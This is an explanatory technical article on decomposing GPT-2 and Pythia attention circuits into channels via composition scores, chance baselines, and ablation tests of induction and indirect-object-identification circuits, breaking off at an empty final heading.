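# Decomposing transformer circuits into channels and testing them by ablation

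## What is a channel between two layers of a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

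Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. They often look for circuits, which are small groups of heads and neurons that together produce some behaviour. Describing a circuit includes explaining how its parts connect. In a transformer, they connect only through one shared vector, which every component takes its input from and adds its output to. A channel is a direction, or a small subspace, in the space of this vector through which a given earlier component can affect a given later one.

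### The residual stream

The name for the shared vector is the residual stream. The model keeps one at every token position, and in GPT-2 small it is 768 numbers long. It starts as the sum of two embeddings, one vector that stands for the token and one that stands for its position in the text. Each head and each MLP then adds its own output. Nothing else happens to the stream, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any layer, the vector at a position is

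x = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs

and this holds exactly. For a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small (layer numbers start at 0) the sum has 67 terms, leaving constant biases aside: two embeddings, 60 heads and 5 MLPs. The model's predictions have the same form. An unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and since that step is linear each logit splits into one contribution per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is convenient to call the earlier component in any such pair the writer and the later one the reader.

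Because all of this is addition and matrix multiplication, the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A channel is therefore generally a direction that mixes many coordinates, and inspecting single coordinates will not reveal it. Channels can connect distant layers, because whatever a layer-0 head adds is still in the sum at layer 11 unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads but only 768 dimensions in its stream, so components have to share directions, and one that reads a particular component's output will often pick up some of another's.

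Layer normalisation changes the vector x before a reader receives it. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a constant. Most of this is a fixed linear operation, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) multiplies it into the reader's weights in advance. Only the division by the standard deviation remains. At each position, it scales every writer's contribution by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. But the standard deviation is computed from the full sum, so removing one writer also slightly changes the scale at which the reader receives all the others.

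### What an attention head computes

A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It computes each by multiplying the stream vector at the relevant position by a learned matrix. In GPT-2 small, each has 64 numbers. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, maps the 64-number result back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the stream at the current position.

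Queries and keys only ever matter through their dot product, so one can merge the two matrices that produce them. Write x for the stream vector at the position that attends and y for the one at the position it attends to. Then

score = xᵀ W_QK y / 8, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

This W_QK is the head's QK matrix. It takes two stream vectors and returns one number, and these numbers determine where the head attends. The value and output matrices merge in the same way into the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ, which determines what the head copies from where it attends. The OV matrix maps one stream vector to another, so a head that attends entirely to y adds W_OV y to the stream.

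Both matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because everything in them passes through a 64-number bottleneck. A head's queries therefore respond to at most 64 of the 768 independent directions in the stream, and the same limit applies to its keys, its values and the directions it writes into. Channels are worth describing mainly because of this limit. It allows two heads to use the same stream and barely interact, whereas without it every earlier component would reach every later one.

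A neuron is even narrower. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with one direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a second direction, scaled by the result, to the stream.

### Splitting an attention score by its writers

Suppose we want to know how one earlier head, the writer, affects where a later head, the reader, attends. The writer has added something to the stream at both positions. So split each vector into the writer's part and the rest: x = x₀ + w and y = y₀ + v, where w and v are the writer's outputs at the two positions. The score is linear in x and linear in y, so it multiplies out like (a + b)(c + d). Dropping the division by 8:

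xᵀ W_QK y = x₀ᵀ W_QK y₀ + x₀ᵀ W_QK v + wᵀ W_QK y₀ + wᵀ W_QK v

| Term | Where the writer enters | Matrix that governs the term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ᵀ W_QK y₀ | nowhere | reader's W_QK |
| x₀ᵀ W_QK v | the reader's keys | reader's W_QK × writer's W_OV |
| wᵀ W_QK y₀ | the reader's queries | reader's W_QKᵀ × writer's W_OV |
| wᵀ W_QK v | keys and queries at once | writer's W_OVᵀ × reader's W_QK × writer's W_OV |

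The products in the last column appear because w and v are outputs of the writer's OV matrix. Influence through the keys is called key composition, and influence through the queries is called query composition. Their formulas differ only in the transpose, which is easy to omit. The main text of Wang's paper prints one formula for both, while its appendix derives the version above, in agreement with Elhage and colleagues. The transpose matters because a writer can align well with what a head's keys respond to and hardly at all with what its queries respond to.

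Wang proves that the last row of the table, the both-sides term, adds no channel of its own. The product in that row is zero if the writer cannot reach the reader's keys, or if it cannot reach the reader's queries. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the both-sides term, suitably normalised, never exceeded 0.35 times the weaker one-sided term. This holds for the weights, but on a particular prompt the both-sides term can still be the largest of the four, because the other terms also depend on what else is in the stream.

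We can also split both vectors into all 67 of their parts, which makes the score of a layer-5 head a sum of 67 × 67 = 4,489 terms. Each term pairs one writer on the query side with one on the key side. Parts other than heads and MLPs work too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the reader's own weights into subcomponents and writes the attention score as a sum over pairs of them, one from the query side and one from the key side.

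The decomposition is exact only up to the softmax. The weight a position receives also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so a term that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, however large it is.

In value composition, an earlier head changes what the reader copies without changing the reader's attention pattern. If the reader attends to y, it adds its W_OV times y₀ + v, and the writer's contribution to that sum is the writer's input multiplied by the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head because, with both attention patterns held fixed, it acts like one more head. The writer moves information from position A to position B, and the reader moves it from B to C. They also used the sizes of the matrix products for query, key and value composition to score how strongly two heads are coupled.

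### Two circuits: induction and indirect object identification

In induction, a model continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. The paper measures both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens.

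Attending to "sat" from the second "cat" is the hard part, because the embedding of "sat" contains no information about which word preceded it in this text. A head in an earlier layer supplies that information. At every position, it attends to the previous token and adds a copy of that token to the stream, so the stream at "sat" also contains information about "cat", in directions that the induction head's keys depend on. The query at the second "cat" comes from that token's own embedding, so it matches the key at "sat". The attention score is therefore high, and the OV matrix copies "sat". In the expansion above, this match comes from the key-side term, with v the output of the previous-token head at "sat". In the two-layer model without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only significant composition they found was key composition with one first-layer head.

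*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a second way to build the same behaviour. The first head is a duplicate-token head. At the second "cat", it attends to the first "cat" and writes that token's position into the stream. The induction head reads this position into its query, matches it with an offset of one against keys that hold positions, and so again attends to "sat". The first head's output therefore affects the induction head's attention through the query-side term. This version needs position information in the stream, which GPT-2's position embeddings provide. Many newer models lack such embeddings and handle position inside the attention score. It isn't possible to determine from a model's output alone which of the two mechanisms it uses.

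In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and work in parallel with the heads that copy single tokens.

The other standard circuit is for indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "After Mary and John reached the office, John gave the keys to". The right next word is "Mary", because John's name has already appeared twice and Mary's only once. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 heads in seven classes. Its core runs as follows:

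- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
- At the final word "to", inhibition heads (four of them, in layers 7 and 8) attend to the second "John" and copy that information over.
- Also at "to", name-mover heads (three, in layers 9 and 10) attend to names in the sentence and copy them to the output. What the inhibition heads wrote steers them away from "John".

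The duplicate-token heads affect the values of the inhibition heads, and the inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers. The circuit also uses key composition, since it contains induction heads that do the same job as the duplicate-token heads and depend on previous-token heads for their keys.

Wang and colleagues found two signals on the link from the inhibition heads to the name movers, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They separated the signals using altered sentences in which one pointed the wrong way while the other stayed intact. Both signals mattered, but the position signal mattered more. A single kind of composition between the same heads can therefore carry more than one message, which a diagram with one arrow per pair of heads cannot show. This is why a channel is defined as a direction or small subspace.

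### Permitted, active and needed channels

The weights are fixed once training ends, so a product like W_QK W_OV shows only which channels the weights permit. It shows what a writer could do to a reader on some input, but not whether the writer ever does it. Wang scored every eligible pair of components in seven models this way and describes the result as a map of potential connectivity, not of traffic.

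A channel is active on a given input if the writer puts something along the direction and this changes what the reader does. Checking this requires running the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does so for one head and one pair of tokens in a single prompt at a time, searching for the signals that made the head attend from one token to the other.

Correlation is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of a channel, because two heads can produce large outputs on the same tokens without either passing anything to the other. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from brain imaging between structural connectivity, which they compute from the weights, and functional connectivity, which they compute from how the sizes of heads' outputs rise and fall together over a text. They note that the two can differ.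 They also had to correct for all heads reading the same stream, which makes heads in the same layer look far more connected than they are.

In principle, the weights give a complete list of candidate channels, since a product of exactly zero rules a channel out. But no one can inspect every small product, and a ranking can miss links that matter. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, mapped GPT-2 small by how much the heads' weight subspaces overlap. Even with the 30 strongest links of each type included, the map lacked some connections of the IOI circuit, including those from the duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head. The overlap for these connections is small, but the earlier study had reported them from interventions on actual sentences.

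A channel is causally needed for a behaviour if removing the channel makes the behaviour worse. Only an intervention can show this, and most interventions so far have removed whole heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero brought models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. The behaviour evidently needs the induction heads, but the experiment doesn't show which of their channels matter, because zeroing a head removes all of its outgoing channels at once. A head may also be needed for one behaviour but not for a related one. When Feucht and colleagues removed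 token-level induction heads, models that would otherwise have copied a text word for word paraphrased it instead.

A head can write to a permitted channel that is strong and sits exactly where theory predicts, yet still be nearly dispensable. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 is a previous-token head and the top key-side writer into all five of the model's induction heads. When Wang froze its output at its average value, the model lost 1.9% of its advantage on repeated text. Freezing random heads in the same layer removed a median of 0.1%, while freezing the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The 1.9% loss could mean either that the head's channels carry little of what the induction heads use, or that they carry a great deal but other heads provide the same information once it is gone.

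## How strongly are two components coupled, and how much would chance give?

To rank head 11 of layer 4 as the top key-side writer into an induction head, one needs a number that is comparable across pairs of components. The usual choice is the coupling coefficient. Write W for the matrix through which the writer adds to the stream and R for the matrix through which the reader takes its input. Then

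C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when nothing the writer can add reaches the reader. For two heads, RW is the matrix product that governs key, query or value composition, and C is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Wang extended it to neurons and to the embedding and unembedding matrices. Between two neurons, C is simply the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

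The calculation is easy to get wrong. A bug affected the diagram that led Elhage and colleagues to conclude that their two-layer model had only one significant composition. Their software reordered the matrices in the product before taking the norm. This kind of reordering preserves the trace and eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The resulting number was very sensitive to the match between induction heads and the previous-token head, and filtered out other composition. In the corrected diagram, that match is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

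### C as an average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, called a singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. In the product RW, each input direction of the reader meets each output direction of the writer. Call the reader's strengths σ_k, the writer's strengths s_l, and the angle between the two directions θ_kl. The other two sets of directions, the reader's outputs and the writer's inputs, have no effect on the norm, so

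‖RW‖² = Σ σ_k² s_l² cos² θ_kl

Since ‖R‖² is the sum of the σ_k² and ‖W‖² is the sum of the s_l², dividing gives

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's total squared strength that falls on its k-th input direction, and q_l is the corresponding share for the writer's l-th output direction. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

If a reader has 90% of its squared strength on one direction and 10% on a second, perpendicular one, a writer with a single output direction gets C² = 0.9 when it writes along the first, 0.1 along the second, and 0.5 halfway between them. The writer's whole output reaches the reader in all three cases, but the reader barely responds to output along the second direction. If the writer instead has the same two output directions as the reader, with the same 90/10 split, then C² = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1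 = 0.82. Even a perfect match scores below 1 when it involves more than one direction, which keeps the scores of whole heads low.

*formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal by Nick Turner and Jack Strand to divide instead by the largest norm that RW could have, given the two sets of singular values. The 90/10 pair above would then score 1. Wang keeps the original denominator because of cases like a reader and a writer that both treat all 768 directions of the stream equally. They match perfectly but don't favor any direction, so their C score equals the level expected from random directions, while the alternative would give them the maximum score. C is therefore better for finding selective channels, and the alternative is better for measuring whether two components agree on which directions matter.

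C ignores scale and sign, which both affect what a channel does. Multiplying all of a head's output weights by ten makes its contribution to the stream ten times larger but leaves C unchanged. The sign is lost because the cosines are squared. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) kept the sign when they compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes. Each MLP block they measured had a small core of strongly coupled neurons, and where initialisation had made both signs equally likely, nearly all of the core neurons wrote against the direction they read. Flipping the sign of what these neurons write moved the model's output toward common tokens, but it would not change C.

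### The chance level

Two unrelated heads in a 768-dimensional space will still overlap a little. If the reader's direction is fixed and the writer's is random, the squared cosines between the writer's direction and any set of 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is favored, so each squared cosine averages 1/768. C² is a weighted average of such terms, so it averages exactly 1/d whatever the weights are, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small this is about 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of 0.036.

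Elhage and colleagues already subtracted an estimate of this kind, made with random matrices, and remarked that most heads in their model composed less than random matrices would. Wang derives the variance too:

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ p_k² − 1/d) × (Σ q_l² − 1/d)

The variance of C² depends on how concentrated the two components are. For two neurons, which have one direction each, the standard deviation in GPT-2 small is about 0.0018, larger than the mean. For two heads that each spread their strength evenly over 64 directions, it is about 0.00003, or 2% of the mean.

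Wang reports each pair's distance from chance in standard deviations, as a z-score. Because the standard deviation for heads is small, a large z-score doesn't imply a strong coupling. In one of Wang's examples, the writer is head 7 of layer 4, the reader is head 10 of layer 8, and the pair scores z = 15.7. A pair with no overlap would score −36, so chance is 36 standard deviations above zero overlap, and this pair's C² of roughly 0.0019 is only about 44% above chance.

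### Most head pairs are far from chance

Wang computed C for every eligible pair of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, a model family with public checkpoints from throughout training. Wang calls a pair super-coupled if its C is at least two standard deviations above chance, and avoidant if it is at least two below. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of the head pairs in each model are one or the other. The table gives the percentage of each, super-coupled first.

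| Model | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, fully trained | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| GPT-2 small, fully trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-6.9B, fully trained | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

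In a model with random weights, components are coupled at chance level, so any departure from chance comes from training. Coupling above chance appears within the first thousand of Pythia's 143,000 steps. Coupling below chance, or avoidance, mostly develops later, although 7% of the value-composition pairs in Pythia-160m already show it at step 1,000. In all seven models, value composition is more often below chance than above it. Wang describes this as active suppression but does not settle why it happens.

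I would not take these percentages to mean that most pairs of heads have a link of their own. The chance level assumes that every direction in the stream is equally likely, but a trained model uses some directions much more than others. For example, in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the share of neurons that read the token embedding above chance exceeds the share that read it below chance by 88 percentage points. Heads that all use the same common directions would score above chance with each other even if no pair had its own link.

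In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 couple mostly to heads one to three layers later. Layer-0 heads couple less strongly than chance would give to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding. The position embedding couples to heads in layers 1 and 2 and to almost no others.

Most pairs of neurons are coupled about as strongly as chance would give, but a small fraction are coupled much more strongly. Among the 623 million eligible pairs in GPT-2 small, random directions would give about 14 with a C of at least 0.2. The trained model has 140,927, and 2,066 of them reach 0.5. The activations of those 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation makes it likely that the model uses some of these connections, but doesn't prove it.

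### Choosing which pairs to call connected

For a map of the model, a cutoff of two standard deviations above chance is too low to be useful, since 47% of GPT-2 small's head pairs would pass it. Wang therefore compares each pair with a group of trained pairs that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between writer and reader. A pair's score is its distance from the group's median C, divided by a measure of spread based on the median absolute deviation. This is an empirical null, meaning that the typical pairs in the data define what counts as unremarkable.

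Using medians for both statistics matters because the data include the strongly coupled pairs. If the mean and standard deviation were used instead, those pairs would inflate the estimated spread by up to five times. That change alone would remove 61% of the edges from the map.

Testing many candidates also produces false positives. GPT-2 small has 9,504 ordered head pairs and three types of composition, which gives 28,512 candidates. Testing each at the 5% level would select about 1,400 edges even if no pair were more strongly coupled than chance would give. Wang uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected edges. For each type of composition, the procedure sorts the m p-values and keeps the k smallest, where k is the largest number such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. This leaves 1,051 edges, or 3.7%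 of the candidates.

The 5% limit depends on the unremarkable pairs in each group following a roughly normal distribution and on real channels being rare. Wang selects no edges from the embedding to the heads because nearly every head reads the embedding, so real channels there aren't rare. Within the head graph too, if all the pairs in a group were strongly coupled, none would stand out and the map would show no edges among them. An edge marks a pair that is unusually strongly coupled for its group, so a missing edge isn't evidence that a pair is uncoupled.

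### Testing the map by freezing a community of heads

A standard clustering algorithm divides the resulting graph into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community of 30 heads contains all five of GPT-2 small's induction heads and two of the three name movers, and this holds for all ten random seeds that Wang tried. This grouping is based only on the weights, so Wang tested whether it matters for the model's behaviour by freezing the whole community and measuring how much induction was left.

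The measure is the induction gain. Each prompt has a start token, then a block of 128 random tokens, then the same block again. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second block only by copying from the first. The gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, it is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Each frozen head adds only its average output over the test corpus to the stream, so it adds no information about the prompt.

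Freezing the 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing each of five random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, destroyed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. With the original 30 frozen, the loss on the second block rose from 0.21 to 11.76 while the loss on the first barely changed, so the model had stopped copying. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats.

When Wang froze only the 25 heads other than the induction heads, this destroyed 72.9%, against 2.8% for matched controls. That and the 60.8% for the five induction heads add up to well over 94.7%, so the two groups' contributions overlap. The 25 heads also matter more together than apart, so ranking heads by their individual effects would have missed nearly all of their joint effect. Head 11 of layer 4 does little alone, and freezing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% for the worst of their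 random controls.

Results in the other models are less clear. The figures are percentages of the induction gain destroyed. The layer-matched controls are new random draws, so the one for GPT-2 small differs slightly from the figure above.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
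| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-Neo provides no support, because freezing almost any 32 heads ruins its copying. In Pythia-2.8B the community includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, so half of each layer-matched control had to come from the community. The size-matched control avoids this problem, but its heads are in different layers. Even if a community of 443 heads contains everything induction needs, knowing that would explain little about how induction works. I think the two smaller GPT-2 models are good evidence that the map's boundary encloses everything induction needs,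 and the others, apart from GPT-Neo, are weaker evidence.

Wang also tested the ranking of neurons. Freezing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest combined coupling into GPT-2 small's induction heads, 2.7% of the model's neurons, removed 19.5% of the gain, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%. Freezing only the top 100 removed 0.6%. In this test, C identified neurons that matter as a group, with the effect spread thinly across them.

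All of these tests concern induction. Wang chose the 30-head community because its function was known in advance, and what the other four communities do, if anything, is unknown. The tests also froze components, never individual edges, so they show that the right heads are in the group, but many of the edges between them could still carry nothing. Wang also derived a two-dimensional subspace by pooling all the heads' couplings. Deleting it removed most of the induction gain in six models, but that result is also possible if many of the edges carry nothing.

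### Why a strong coupling may carry no signal

Because the residual stream is crowded, we should expect some strong connections in the weights to be idle. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) showed that in very small networks, overlapping directions produce connections that don't help with the training task. These connections are side effects of the compression and are essentially noise.

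Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output token raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking weights by their estimated effect on the model's output probabilities worked far better than ranking them by size, and removing the bottom 70% under this ranking degraded the model by about 0.01 nats.

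These are weights between single tokens and features, so the result doesn't apply directly to C between two heads. But heads share a crowded residual stream, and C, like these weights, contains no information about which directions are ever active together.

### Measuring overlap without the strengths

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* offers an alternative to C as a measure of potential connectivity. The projection kernel measures how much two 64-dimensional subspaces overlap, ignoring how strongly a head uses each direction. The computation first pairs the two closest directions, one from the writer's output subspace and one from the reader's input subspace. It then pairs the next closest directions perpendicular to the first pair, and continues until all 64 dimensions are used. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines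 of the angles between paired directions. It runs from 0 to 64 and can be read as a count of shared dimensions. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

The projection kernel equals (64 × C)² if all of each head's singular values are first set equal. Yamagiwa and colleagues object to using the singular values because they let a few dominant directions determine the score, and because C changes substantially under a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. Wang keeps them because they are part of how a head works. For example, if a head's keys respond to some direction but its queries never produce anything that matches it, that direction can't affect attention. C uses the whole QK matrix, so it gives that direction no weight, whereas a measure built from the key matrix alone counts it in full.

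Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. This is a problem for maps of the couplings between heads, because those maps show the top pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by how well their top-ranked pairs pick out 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the IOI circuit. The projection kernel scored 0.395 on average and C scored 0.265, out of a possible 1. The projection kernel also scored higher in two other small models. However, the test checks whether the heads in a highly ranked pair have known roles, not whether the link between them is real. It also favours whichever measure suits the IOI task, so I don't think it settles which measure is better at finding channels.

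The two papers largely agree on how to set a chance baseline. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the coupling that random subspaces would give, but warn against using it for significance tests because trained weights differ noticeably from it even where they come closest. They recommend a baseline built from the observed weights, which Wang's empirical null provides.

Scoring whole heads can hide a real interaction, because C averages over all the directions that two heads use and a strong match along one of them can disappear in the average. A better null or a larger sample doesn't fix this. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed composition scores for heads they already knew to interact, and found that these were not reliably higher than the scores of random heads.

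## How can one coupling be split into separate channels?

Suppose a writer has 64 equally strong output directions, and a reader responds to one of them and to nothing else. That direction holds 1/64 of the writer's squared strength, so C² for the pair is only 1/64, or about 0.016. The score is low because it also counts the writer's other 63 directions. The same direction scored alone would get 1.

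When the reader is a head, its own directions dilute the score again. If the reader also spreads its strength evenly over 64 directions, a perfect match between one direction of each head adds only 1/64 × 1/64 to C². With all the other directions at chance, C² is about 16% above the chance level. A trained model has so many pairs above chance that this one would hardly stand out. But the writer's matching direction, scored alone against the same reader, would score 12 times the chance level.

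### Scoring the parts of a head

Scoring directions separately doesn't require a new measure, because C² for a whole head is already an average over them:

C² = Σ q_l C_l²

As before, q_l is the share of the writer's squared strength on its l-th output direction. C_l is the coupling between that direction alone and the reader.

The directions come from the SVD of the writer's OV matrix:

W_OV = Σ s_l a_l b_lᵀ

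A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these rank-one terms, with input directions b_l, output directions a_l and strengths s_l. If the head attends entirely to a position with stream vector y, term l adds s_l (b_l · y) a_l to the stream. The term measures y along b_l and writes the result, a single number, along a_l, so a reader can receive only that number through it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in the same way.

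The QK matrix splits similarly, with strengths σ_k and directions u_k and v_k. Dropping the division by 8 again, the attention score becomes

score = Σ σ_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y)

A term raises the score a lot only if the attending position has a large component along u_k, the attended position has a large component along v_k, and the two components have the same sign.

The search for a channel then has four steps:

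1. Choose a writer, a reader and a type of composition, and split the writer's OV matrix into its terms.
2. Compute C between each term and the reader's QK or OV matrix.
3. Check whether any term scores far above the others.
4. Remove or change that term while the model runs, and name it after the effect.

### The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues introduced this method in *Talking Heads*, where they applied it to the IOI circuit after whole-head scores had proved too noisy. They write 8.6 for head 6 of layer 8 and add a third number for the term, starting at 0 for the strongest. The coupling between term 8.6.2 and the queries of name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the head's other terms. The other three inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) also each have a dominant term.

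One step earlier in the circuit, the duplicate-token head 3.0 couples to the values of the inhibition heads mainly through two terms, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. In long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, these two directions separate the repeated tokens from the rest quite well.

To test the inhibition terms, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights by setting one singular value at a time to zero. They measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the name that occurs once minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. The score averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing an inhibition head's best-coupled term usually lowered the score by 7–14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. These drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 terms in one of four heads.

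A second test, which kept a single term in each inhibition head and deleted all the others, gives stronger evidence. Keeping the terms best coupled to the reader gave an inhibition score of 0.3, so four terms out of 256 preserved nearly half of the original score. Keeping the terms with the largest singular values gave a score of 0.04, so coupling was a much better guide than singular value to which terms matter.

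The next experiment tested what the channel carries by replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the output direction of 8.10.1 on 200 sentences, half of them with the correct name first. Changing the multiple one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and changing it the other way made the head avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and terms from outside the channel did not have this effect. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about Mary or John, so the channel must represent position rather than identity. This agrees with the position signal Wang and colleagues had found on the same link.

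Merullo and colleagues also patched the channel, replacing the activation along it with its value from a minimally different sentence. The patch removed 97.5% of the correct name's average logit lead over the wrong one (the fractional logit-difference decrease), where 100% would make the two names level on average. But the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases (the interchange accuracy). One possible reason it didn't switch more often is that the inhibition heads also send a signal about which name to avoid, and patching a position channel would leave that signal in place. A direction that other researchers had optimised by gradient descent for this task reached 111.5% on the first measure and 45.1% on the second. The direction taken from the weights comes fairly close to that, although patching a subspace can also have effects through pathways that the model doesn't normally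 use.

### Using the channel to pick items from a list

With two names, the channel only has to distinguish first from second. To test it with more candidates, the same study used prompts that list several items and then repeat all but one in shuffled order. The model has to supply the missing item. Its accuracy falls as the list gets longer, and it tends to choose the last item.

Scaling a single term could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last item in the list, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore combined the top terms of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 into a three-dimensional space and tried a grid of points in it. Points in different regions moved attention to different items. Each item added to the list took up another wedge of the space, and the wedges began to break up at around nine or ten items.

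Setting the three terms to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items. These gains show that the space controls which item the model picks. They don't offer a way to make the model better at finding the answer, because the researchers used the right answer's position to choose the region. Crowding in the space is a plausible cause of failures on long lists, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes.

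Merullo and colleagues also found the channel outside GPT-2, in Pythia-160m, where one term dominates inhibition head 6.6. Adding the fully trained term to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

They also used the weights to look for unknown connections. Among the heads before layer 9, head 8.3 has the strongest single term into head 9.9's queries, but it isn't in the IOI circuit. Removing that term changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something else: from a verb such as "reading", it puts about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun that could be the verb's object, and about 5% on one that could not. Steering along its top term increased head 9.9's average attention to the token that 8.3 attends to, from 9% to 12%, but the results were inconsistent across examples.

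### Keys and rotary position embeddings

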